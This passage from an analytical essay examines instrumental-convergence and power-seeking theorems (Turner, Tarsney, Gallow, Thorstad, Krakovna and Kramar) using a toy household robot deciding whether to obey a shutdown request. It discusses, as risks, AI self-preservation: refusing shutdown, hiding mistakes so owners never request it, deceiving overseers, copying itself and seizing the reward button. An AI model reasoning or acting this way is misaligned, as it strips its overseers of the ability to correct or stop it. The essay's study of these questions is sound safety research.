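This offers only limited reassurance. Trust, like the vase, is easier to break than to mend. An agent that keeps its options open therefore has a reason not to break it, but only while the options that depend on trust are worth having. An agent that valued people only for their usefulness would have the same reason, and it might behave well for years and then stop.

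The restart in this model also matters because the theorem about shutdown assumes that the off state is terminal. If the owner always restarts the robot one step later, that assumption fails, and a farsighted robot loses almost no POWER from the pause, as with any step that can be undone. A longer pause can reduce POWER more, roughly in proportion to its length. People accept a similar pause when they have a general anaesthetic.

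People would be less willing to have surgery if the surgeon planned to change what they cared about. An owner might switch a robot off to retrain it, and the retrained robot might no longer pursue its old goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the preservation of final goals among the commonly proposed convergent aims. If a machine that wants more paperclips comes to want fewer, there will probably be fewer paperclips. A shutdown can therefore permanently end the pursuit of a goal even if the hardware can be switched back on. The calculation above assumes that the robot still has the same goals when it is switched back on.

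### Power among several agents

The original definition of POWER treats other people as part of the environment, which hides the fact that they have goals of their own. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends the definition to several players. A player's power is the reward it could expect from its best response to what the others are doing, averaged over the goals it might have.

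Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. A team member has the most power over the result when teammates carry out every instruction, and the least when they sabotage everything. Between these extremes, the team might be in a Nash equilibrium, where each person pursues their own aims as well as they can, given what the others do.

He proves that in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' total power is at least the fixed sum of their rewards, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a chess win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If two beginners are playing, an excellent strategy would beat either of them, so each has the power to win and their total power is close to 2. As they improve, each becomes harder to beat, and the total falls towards the fixed sum of 0.

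Chess players have completely opposed interests, while an owner and a household robot usually don't. Stavrianos suspects, but does not prove, that when all players have identical rewards, each can have as much power as in its best case. A learner with some sympathy for the people around it falls between completely opposed and identical rewards.

Some evidence comes from a series of simulations that includes *Instrumental convergence*, by Harris and simonsdsuo (2022). An earlier part of the series placed a "human" and an "AI" on a three-by-three grid, where each agent's rewards could depend on both agents' positions. The human learned first, and the AI then learned the best response to the human's fixed behaviour. When both had the same rewards, their POWER was identical in every state, and the human gained POWER when the AI stood in the centre, where the AI had the most freedom to move.

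When the human's and the AI's rewards were unrelated, the human had less POWER in states that gave the AI more options. Across all 81 combinations of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so unrelated rewards were enough to put them in conflict even though neither could block the other. Under one way of mixing identical and unrelated rewards, the conflict disappeared on average once the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

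The threshold of 0.2 is specific to that small grid and that way of mixing rewards. A correlation can also mislead, because an AI could agree with a human about most states and still give its highest reward to the state the human likes least. More importantly, the human in the simulation never reacts to the AI. This is a reasonable model of someone facing an agent that learns far faster than they do, but it omits the withdrawal of trust that discouraged refusal in the household.

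Shared goals don't ensure that power is shared either. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis use a different notion of power and argue that agents trained only to do well at a common task can let power concentrate in one agent. If that agent fails or is hostile, it could ruin the result for everyone.

### Which options power can rank

Tarsney studies whether there is a general way to tell if refusing or complying gives more power when both close some futures. The model does not assume rewards at every step. An agent moves through a finite decision tree to one of at least three final outcomes, choosing whatever gives it the highest expected utility. Its utilities are random, and every outcome has the same prospects of being valuable. No pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes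 equally.

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A measure is *weakly* convergent if, whenever it ranks situation A above situation B, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose A, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses A with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the conditions above.

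He then compares the probabilities of outcomes that an agent could bring about from each situation. There are four ways in which A can offer more power than B:

| What A offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Everything B offers, and more | Strict |
| Everything B offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of everything B offers, and more | Weak only |
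| A relabelled copy of everything B offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Strict |

The relabelled copy in the third row is the most similar to Turner and colleagues' condition. It gives only weak convergence because the extra options may not benefit the agents that would otherwise choose B. In Tarsney's example, B is a gamble that favors outcome 1 over outcome 2. A offers the same gamble with the outcomes swapped, and another that favors outcome 2 even more. An agent that prefers outcome 1 still chooses B, so a random agent is equally likely to choose A or B.

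The first row avoids the Dreamland problem, since dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change whether A includes everything in B. Tarsney uses it to argue that survival is convergent. A dead agent can't act, and a living one could get the same result by choosing to do nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. He admits that this involves some idealization, but among people it involves a lot. For example, a robot that refuses its owner's request to switch off and then stands motionless has not reproduced the results of switching off, because the owner now knows that it disobeyed.

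Once each choice offers something that the other lacks, there may be no ranking at all. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents tend to choose. With ten possible outcomes, his proof compares these two choices:

- **Veto:** the agent eliminates one outcome, and chance picks evenly among the other nine.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/4, and each of the others has probability 1/12.

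An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and dreads one should choose the veto, which guarantees a good outcome, whereas the boost gives an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome, compared with 1/9 under the veto. So neither choice gives more power in a sense that predicts the behavior of both agents. A learner that dreads rejection but is content with most lives among people who like it resembles the first agent. It would care more about avoiding a few disasters than about controlling exactly what happens.

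The predictions become more definite when an agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation can be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its utilities are. Nobody will ever have power that complete, but the value of a situation changes gradually with what the agent can do there, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. In a world of many competing agents, even the strongest can't expect to get close to absolute power, and trying is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet private life. We can then predict much less about what an agent will do from the usefulness of power.

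An agent of roughly human ability, working among people and other machines, fits this crowded world. It is near the top of the household table, where it needs people for most of what it could do and refusal may close off more futures than it keeps open. This assumes that the agent acts alone. Thousands of copies that trust one another might not need human cooperation, even if any single copy would.

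A far more capable agent is nearer the bottom of the table. It could replace much of the help that people give it, anticipate their reactions and perhaps hide its disobedience, so losing their trust would rule out fewer possible futures. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

Even then, power over people doesn't have to come at their expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way. A learner that wants freely given approval also benefits from people being able to withhold it. If it forced them to approve,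 it would control what they said but wouldn't get the freely given approval it wanted.

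## From most reward functions to one particular goal

The theorems count over all permutations of a reward function, but a household robot has only one, which its designers chose. Tarsney says the random utilities in his model are meant to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals. People who build a learner and choose to reward it for sympathy and approval are not ignorant in that way, though they may be wrong about what it will end up wanting.

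### An agent that values shutdown

Thorstad makes the objection with the eight-state building. Suppose an agent assigns 3 to the off state, 2 to each of L1 and L2, 1 to each of R1 and R2, and 0 to the corridor and the two doorways. It should shut down. If we swap the values of the off state and R2, it should go right. If we instead swap the values of the off state and L1, it should go left and stay there. Shutdown is strictly the best long-run outcome in 321 of the orbit's 1,680 members, or about 19%. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the other versions, which Thorstad calls "motivationally inert", have no effect on its behavior.

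He thinks the defenders of the theorems must have nearby possible agents in mind. On this reading, the agent was lucky to get the values it did. A slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the other 1,679 sets of values, so anyone who trains many such agents should expect many to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady at a crossing at 1 and robbing her at −100. A man with these values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been that man, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If blackmail and murder are added as options, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values favor a crime, but adding them doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

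The same is true of a machine that can stop or continue at each of a million steps and receives a reward only if it stops at one particular step. There are a million such reward functions, and continuing at the first step is optimal for 999,999 of them. A designer who wants the machine to stop at step 436 can write 436 into the reward function, and the number of other possible reward functions doesn't make this any harder.

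The count could still matter if the designer makes mistakes. If a mistake replaces 436 with a random number, the agent will almost certainly run too long, because 99.96% of the possible steps come later. So the count may indicate which way errors tend to go, but not how often they happen. Even then, the errors have to be random, and many aren't, such as miscounting by one and getting 435 or 437.

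Thorstad's reply also has a weakness. His old-lady example works because he already has decent values, but a new kind of learner might not acquire them. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but an agent can conclude that something is better without preferring it, as the sociopaths Byrnes cites do.

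### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow deliberately grants the defenders' assumption that goals are drawn at random. He thinks it is fair to worry that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this concern aside and asks what would follow if the AI's desires really were random. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. Our uncertainty about each number is symmetric around the same average, so we expect no outcome to satisfy her more than any other. Learning how much she likes one outcome would tell us nothing about how much she likes the rest.

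For any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, however, some are more likely than others to be the best of all. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of our uncertainty about how good an act will seem to her is proportional to

√(the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible outcomes)

This is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias is modest in Gallow's illustration, where Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

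He finds two other biases, one of which favors keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and then certainly choose *a*. Keeping them is better if *a* or *b* with her present desires is worth more than *a* after the change. If the three values are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of this is two-thirds.

The remaining bias favors choices that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, since she takes the first prize in only one of her possible plans. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that the bias isn't towards survival. Suppose Sia can either end the game alive or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. More of her plans begin with roulette,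 so she is more likely to play.

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, technology or better cognition, and concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false. His result about pairs of acts doesn't establish that conclusion on its own. An agent might have a thousand plans, 999 of which begin with buying tools. If we compare any two plans, either is equally likely to be better, but the best of the thousand almost certainly begins with buying tools. Gallow uses the same reasoning in the prize game. His disagreement with Turner and colleagues is therefore narrower than it looks, and is mostly about whether gathering resources or removing people opens up more plans in the situations an AI would face.

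His argument about the size of the effects is stronger. One outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses instrumental convergence to argue that human override is a disadvantage to agents whatever their goals, but concedes that knowing the direction of an effect without its size is enough to identify an incentive, not to predict behavior.

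The independence assumption is the least plausible part of the model for a learner with social rewards. Someone who values a friend's trust values it in many different places and at different times, so once we know how much such an agent likes a few outcomes, we can guess a lot about how much it likes the others.

### Several goals and a request

Most informal arguments for convergence consider one goal at a time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that they treat an intelligent agent as a single optimizer with one overriding goal, while biological intelligence has to make trade-offs. Thorstad (2026) makes a logical version of this objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but it doesn't follow that survival helps with the whole set, which may also include respect for what people want. Predicting resistance to shutdown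 therefore requires assumptions about which goals are in the set and how much each one weighs.

This defeats the simple argument from one goal, but it is less of a problem for the theorems, which already cover rewards that combine several goals. Having several goals helps the sceptic only if the weights are not a random sample, which was Thorstad's first objection, or if the agent compromises in a way that no single reward function can represent.

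Having several goals matters more when the owner makes a request. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed to what it expects when it is, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One of these assumptions is that the agent doesn't care how it treated the button, only what happens as a result.

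Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather obey. A request to shut down can change an agent's choice in the same way. It can also change the agent's beliefs, since a person who urgently wants the agent off may know that something is going wrong.

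A learner that cares about its owner's approval plausibly resembles the dog, in that it cares whether it has defied a request or never received one. This gives it a reason to comply with requests but not necessarily a reason to let people make them. A robot that hates disobeying could hide the broken plates so that its owner never thinks of switching it off. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem covers this case, because it requires that agents neither resist shutdown requests nor try to prevent them.

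### When reward depends on a few features

In a realistic world, designers reward features, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, rather than writing a separate reward for each state, so every state with the same features gets the same reward. Turner listed this as a limitation in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. Most permutations of a feature-based reward function still favor power-seeking in the situations his theorems cover, but they may give different rewards to states with the same features, so there may be no practical way to specify them.

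Suppose the household robot's reward depends only on whether its owner trusts it. The owner has asked it to switch off. It can comply, talk the owner into letting it cook or garden instead, or disobey. If it complies, it counts as trusted.

| Final outcome | Trusted? | Actual reward | Reversed reward | Another permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off as asked | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking with the owner's agreement | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
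| Gardening with the owner's agreement | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking in defiance | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gardening in defiance | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hiding in the cellar | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

There are 20 ways to distribute three 1s and three 0s over these outcomes. In ten of them, the off state gets 0 and staying on is strictly better. In the other ten, the off state gets 1 and ties with two other outcomes. By the theorems' method of counting, then, ten cases favor staying on and none favor switching off.

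But a reward that depends only on trust can produce just two of the 20, the actual reward and its reverse. It can't produce the last column, which gives different rewards to two outcomes with the same level of trust. The theorem's inequality still holds for the remaining two. The reverse, which rewards the robot for being distrusted, favors staying on, and the actual reward gives a tie.

Under the actual reward, switching off is worth as much as cooking or gardening with the owner's agreement, and all three are worth more than defiance. An extra 0.1 for cooking breaks this tie and makes cooking with the owner's agreement the best outcome, worth 1.1. If the owner insists that the robot switch off, doing so is still worth 1, while cooking in defiance is worth only 0.1. A small preference for activity therefore gives the robot a reason to persuade its owner to let it stay on, but not to disobey.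 Whether this is harmless depends on how the robot persuades people.

Features don't always favor shutdown. Suppose the robot's reward has a separate weight for each of nine activities and one for being off. If all ten weights are different, nine-tenths of the ways to assign them favor staying on, the same share as with ten separate states. As with Dreamland, the result depends on how many different things the agent can care about and which of them it can have only while it is running.

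The result for the trusting household also depends on how the off state is scored. A robot that is off receives no approval. If it cares about its owner's trust, that trust may be just as valuable while the robot is off. But if it cares about *experiencing* its owner's trust, the off state is worth 0, the same as permanent disgrace. Any chance of being forgiven later would then make defiance better than compliance. These two robots could have identical reward functions and behave identically for years, as long as nobody switched them off permanently.

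### The goal an agent learns

Choosing the reward carefully is therefore not enough. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward changes an agent by making it more likely to repeat the rewarded behavior in similar situations, and that it doesn't usually specify the agent's goals.

His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having such thoughts. The same applies to a robot trained to put trash away by someone who presses a reward button whenever it succeeds. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has built up habits of thought about trash, so it has no particular reason to press the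 button itself. It also has a reason not to, because pressing the button would teach it to want button presses, and then it would stop putting trash away.

Turner argues that when training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favors seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

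How far this applies to a brain-like learner is disputed. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without using a model of the world to plan. A brain-like learner does plan with a model. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. If a planner searches for whatever its reward function scores highest, then reward is its target. But on Byrnes's account, the learner plans with wants it has developed from its innate rewards through experience. The essay quotes Byrnes complaining that experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if such agents planned to maximize future reward.

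People seem to want both things and the feelings those things give them. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. A learner with social rewards might likewise want both to be trusted and to feel trusted, without anyone having chosen the balance between the two.

The distinction between reward and goal weakens both sides of the argument. Thorstad's agent was safe because its values favored shutdown, but designers choose the agent's rewards, not the values it later develops. The theorems are also less relevant, because permuting a reward function no longer describes a range of goals that the agent might have had. Turner drew this conclusion about his own work in 2023, when he added a note to his post on the scaling law calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to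 alignment".

An agent that doesn't seek reward may still seek control over it. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values in ways the AI wouldn't endorse. This is the desire preservation that survived Gallow's analysis.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) avoid much of this difficulty in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by proving a theorem about learned goals. They divide the states of an MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in the visited states are optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, which may differ from the reward its trainers used.

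For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit this training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. The off state and every state it could reach by carrying on are also new, so training doesn't fix their rewards. Swapping those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another.

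In their model, the agent collects the off state's reward once, whereas the household robot collected it at every step. If the agent can keep returning to a state, it collects that state's reward on each visit. Suppose the kitchen is such a state and γ is 0.75. If the robot goes there and stays, its discounted total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 + … = 4 times the kitchen's reward.

| Goal | Value of switching off | Value of the kitchen | Best choice |
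|---|---|---|---|
| Off 6, kitchen 1 | 6 | 4 | Switch off |
| After the swap: off 1, kitchen 6 | 1 | 24 | Refuse |
| Off 3, kitchen 1 | 3 | 4 | Refuse |
| After the swap: off 1, kitchen 3 | 1 | 12 | Refuse |

The kitchen's reward counts four times and the off state's counts once, so switching off can be best only if the off state has the higher reward. The swap gives that higher reward to the kitchen, so the robot now refuses. This means the swap turns every goal that favors switching off into one that favors refusal. As the last two rows show, it doesn't always turn a goal that favors refusal into one that favors switching off.

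If there are n such states, each goal that favors shutdown produces n goals that don't. These n goals are all different because the high reward ends up in a different place in each. So if the agent is farsighted enough for each state's reward to count more than once, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals with a strict preference favor avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

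This theorem improves on the original count because it permutes only the part of the goal that training left open. The value the robot places on everything it encountered in training stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't rely on versions of Thorstad who rob the old ladies he has spent his life helping.

However, training may rule out more goals than the proof assumes. Suppose that throughout its training the robot could have walked into the cellar and locked the door, but never did. If its goal gave the cellar an enormous reward, staying out would not have been optimal, so that goal isn't training-compatible. Swapping a high reward into the cellar therefore produces a goal outside the training-compatible set. The swapped goal stays in the set only if the agent could not have reached the new states during training, or if their rewards are too low to have made visiting them optimal. The first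 condition is easy to meet in CoinRun, because the levels are separate. But a learner growing up in a household passes up opportunities every day, and each one narrows the range of goals it could have.

Krakovna and Kramar describe their assumptions as simplifications and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. Three of these assumptions look different for a brain-like learner.

### A goal drawn at random

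Thorstad disputes the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. In his example, a person comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time and can walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. If every goal that fits the person's past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most a half, and would fall as we added further misdeeds to the list. But someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone too, because learners represent situations through features such as theft and danger, and carry these over to new cases.

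The CoinRun result supports him. A reward function drawn at random from those that fit the training could send the agent to almost any spot in a new level, but the agent went to the end, where it had always been rewarded during training.

The assumption is even harder to justify for a brain-like learner. Its innate rewards respond to a few kinds of event, and it builds its goals from concepts it has already learned. For example, it is hard to see how it would acquire a wish to be trusted in the kitchen but distrusted in any room painted after its training ended, even though that wish would fit its past behavior perfectly.

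Suppose there is a 90% chance that the learner's goal extends sensibly to shutdown requests, so that it complies, and a 10% chance that its goal in new situations is a random draw. With nine revisitable states and no ties, the chance that it refuses is at least 9%. With a million such states, that chance rises only to about 10%. The theorem's large majority applies to the random draw, and the probability of a random draw depends on how the learner generalizes.

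Yet CoinRun is also an example of an agent learning the wrong goal. A social learner could end up wanting its owner's trust, or praise, or never to be caught doing wrong, and these goals would lead to different behavior in situations that training never covered. In his other paper, Thorstad describes a similar failure, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He answers that such examples come from very simple systems, and that broad training narrows the range of errors. He adds that an error would be dangerous in his sense only if the agent gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm.

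Thorstad's evidence about modern systems is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the right answer and would give it when asked, but an agent that wanted only praise would give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that current training may offer little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that including more would improve safety.

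So the random draw is a poor model of how a brain-like learner would generalize. If we reject it, we can no longer use the 90% figure, but we don't get a new estimate either. Whether the learner resists shutdown depends on which of a few plausible goals it has learned, and counting states doesn't help us tell which.

### Rewards below zero

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative reward. Adding a constant to every reward could remove the negative ones, but it would also change how the robot's options compare. The robot collects the off state's reward only once in this model, so the longer it stays on, the more the constant adds to its total. In the earlier household model, the constant would not affect the comparison, because the robot collects a reward at every step whether it is on or off.

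If γ is again 0.75 and the rewards are −1 for the off state and −2 for the kitchen, switching off is worth −1 and the kitchen −8, so the robot should switch off. Swapping the rewards makes them worth −2 and −4, so it should still switch off, and the proof's key step fails. If we add 3 to both of the original rewards, switching off is worth 2 and the kitchen 4, so the robot should refuse to switch off. Assuming non-negative rewards means assuming that continued existence never lowers the robot's total reward.

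Human rewards don't fit this assumption, because pain, loneliness and embarrassment are unpleasant, and a learner with humanlike social rewards would have equivalents of some of them. While the learner is on good terms with people, most of its experience may be positive, and the assumption does little harm. After an open refusal, it might face months of people's anger. The values of those states matter most in deciding whether to refuse, and they are the most likely to be negative.

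This gives the learner a reason to comply, but also reasons to do other things. A robot that finds its owner's anger painful could apologize, leave, or make sure the owner never finds out what it did. Negative rewards invalidate the proof, but we can't tell from that alone which of these the robot would choose. The learner's choice also depends a lot on whether it imagines being off as a neutral absence of experience or as something bad, such as the end of its friendships.

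### After training ends

The theorem's last assumption is that the agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. This fits an agent that learns in one environment and then works, with its goal frozen, in a completely different one.

A brain-like learner keeps learning after deployment. If it has social rewards, people's approval and disappointment continue to train it every day. The first request to switch off for the night is new to it, but after a hundred nights it knows what the request means, how people react when it complies, and that they start it again in the morning.

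The proof changes in two ways. Familiar states no longer count towards n, because their rewards are not free to vary. And if the agent can move back and forth between familiar and unfamiliar states, swapping rewards among the unfamiliar ones may make some of its past behavior suboptimal, which rules out the new goal.

This doesn't automatically favor compliance. If the robot can refuse and still return to a familiar life that it enjoys, that life is a known reason to refuse. But refusing could lose the owner's trust, and then the robot may not be able to return. As more of the world becomes familiar, the theorem's guarantee weakens, and the prediction depends more on what the learner has learned about the people around it.

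Continued correction is also limited because people can react only to what they notice. A learner that hides its mistakes gets approval for hiding them, and its goal may shift toward doing so. If it understands that its owner's reactions are changing what it wants, it may also prefer to avoid some of those reactions, for the reason Pope gave about the button.

Greater ability could bring the original assumption back. Suppose the learner has spent years in a household where it could not have resisted shutdown. It then becomes able to copy itself to other machines, or to predict its owner well enough to deceive him whenever it likes. Even if its surroundings haven't changed, its earlier restraint is poor evidence about what it will do now, because it never had the chance to turn these options down and nobody ever approved or disapproved of its using them.

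The learner still brings its old concepts to the new situation, so a wish not to betray people might also keep it from secretly copying itself. If it doesn't, people's disapproval may come too late to correct the learner. A person who breaks a friend's trust for the first time usually has to live among people who know about it and can learn from that, but a learner that has made itself impossible to switch off may never again depend on anyone's good opinion.

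## How far ahead the agent looks

The household robot agreed to switch off at γ = 0.5 and refused at γ = 0.9, with the same rewards both times. Its patience, γ, also affects how many reward functions favor refusal. If it refuses, it must first take one unrewarded step on the stairs, so it should refuse only if γ times the better of the kitchen and garden rewards exceeds the reward for being off. Of the six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.6 and 0.2, none favors refusal if γ is below 0.2. Two do if γ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and four do if it is above 0.6, so most assignments favor staying on only if the robot is fairly patient.

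### Results for patient and impatient agents

Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, holds at every discount rate, but only if the agent's options match step by step. It means very little at γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the next state. In the building with two rooms, this agent compares only the doorways, not the rooms behind them. Turner and colleagues point out that if all rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the left and right doorways are equally likely to be better. The proposition still holds in this case because it allows ties.

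The corollary about shutdown doesn't need step-by-step matching, but it concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. An ordinary discounting agent behaves the same way once γ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the rewards. If the kitchen is worth 1 and being off is worth 0.99, the household robot should refuse shutdown only if γ is above 0.99. If being off is worth 0.999, γ must be above 0.999. For any particular set of rewards, some γ below 1 is high enough, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

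### How patient is patient enough

The theorem about trained agents covers γ below 1, and it comes with a threshold that we can calculate. Krakovna and Kramar's proof can use an alternative to shutdown only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than 1. Suppose the agent first reaches a place at step d and then stays there. The total is

γ^(d−1) + γ^d + γ^(d+1) + … = γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ)

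Setting this equal to 1 gives the threshold.

| Step at which the agent arrives | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

The threshold rises slowly because the agent stays permanently once it arrives, which makes up for much of the delay. If it arrived at step 10 and could then return only every tenth step, γ would have to be above 0.93 instead of 0.82.

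Below the threshold, swapping rewards may no longer turn compliance into refusal. At γ = 0.7, a place the agent reaches at step 10 has a total discount weight of only 0.13. If that place has reward 5 and the off state has reward 1, the place is worth about 0.67 and the agent should switch off. Swapping the two rewards makes switching off even more attractive.

A more patient agent also has more alternatives above the threshold, which strengthens the guarantee. Suppose a house has nine lasting places, three that the robot reaches at step 2, three at step 10 and three at step 100. At γ = 0.75, only the nearest three count, so at least 75% of the training-compatible goals with a strict preference favor refusal. This minimum rises to 86% at γ = 0.9, where six places count, and to 90% at γ = 0.99, where all nine do.

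These thresholds depend on the length of a step, which the modeller chooses. Take an agent whose discount rate is 0.8 per hour and a place it reaches in the tenth hour. With one-hour steps, the total is 0.67, which is too low. With one-minute steps, the same discounting gives a γ of about 0.996 per step, and the total for arriving at minute 600 is about 29. The agent and the journey are the same, but the off state now gives one minute's worth of reward per step instead of an hour's worth. Dividing time into shorter steps changes the result here, as Dreamland did by dividing the off state into more places. A learner modelled on the brain has no obvious natural step, so we can't simply look up its γ and compare it with the table.

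### What the off state pays

The theorems also score shutdown differently. The agent receives the off state's reward at every step in Turner and colleagues' model but only once in Krakovna and Kramar's. A third possible rule gives no reward for the off state. The table applies each rule to the household robot, for which going to the kitchen is worth 0.5 at γ = 0.5.

| What the off state pays | Value of switching off at γ = 0.5 | Best choice | Versions favoring refusal at γ = 0.5 | Versions favoring refusal at γ = 0.9 |
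|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its reward at every step | 0.6 | Switch off | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Its reward once | 0.3 | Refuse | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | Refuse | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

At γ = 0.5, the choice of rule is enough to take the robot from usually complying to always refusing.

An agent won't always refuse an outcome that gives it no reward, however. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied idealized agents that maximize expected reward in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and defined death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and does nothing. They proved that such an agent treats death as a permanent state with reward 0. An agent that knows how its world works will avoid certain death if all its rewards are positive, and will choose it whenever it can if they are all negative.

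Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device, by designing an agent that ends itself once it becomes capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

A brain-like learner receives no rewards after someone switches it off, because its steering subsystem is off too. If it cared only about its own future rewards, the last row of the table would describe it. If it is willing to be switched off, the reason must therefore be what it feels beforehand or what it values about the world after shutdown.

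Approval felt before shutdown has to outweigh everything the learner would gain by staying on. Suppose staying on is worth 1 per step, and agreeing to switch off brings a single burst of approval on the next step and nothing after that. The approval would have to be worth more than 10 at γ = 0.9, more than 100 at γ = 0.99 and more than 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so brief praise has less influence on a more patient learner. Anger after a refusal could matter more, because it could lower the value of many later steps.

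An agent that cares about the world after it is gone is different. For the robot that valued its owner's trust whether or not it was there to experience it, the rule that gives reward at every step would be a reasonable model of its goal, though not of its rewards. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes an extreme version of this, in which a pure reward maximizer would probably choose to die if it grew up believing death would bring it maximal reward forever, but probably not if it expected minimal reward forever.

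The learner can't find out from experience which belief is right. Martin and colleagues show an odd result of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its world was always safe, because it can't learn from dying, the one event that would prove otherwise. A household learner could at least hear about permanent shutdown from other people, but its attitude would still have to come from those accounts and from similar experiences, such as being switched off for the night.

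### How people discount delayed rewards

Human patience is the natural starting point for guessing a brain-like learner's. The review *Sense of agency and decision making* gives a popular formula for it, known as hyperbolic discounting:

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

Here D(t) is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps after a delay t, and a larger α means more impatience. Discount rates vary a lot between people. Children and people with substance-use disorders discount more steeply than healthy adults.

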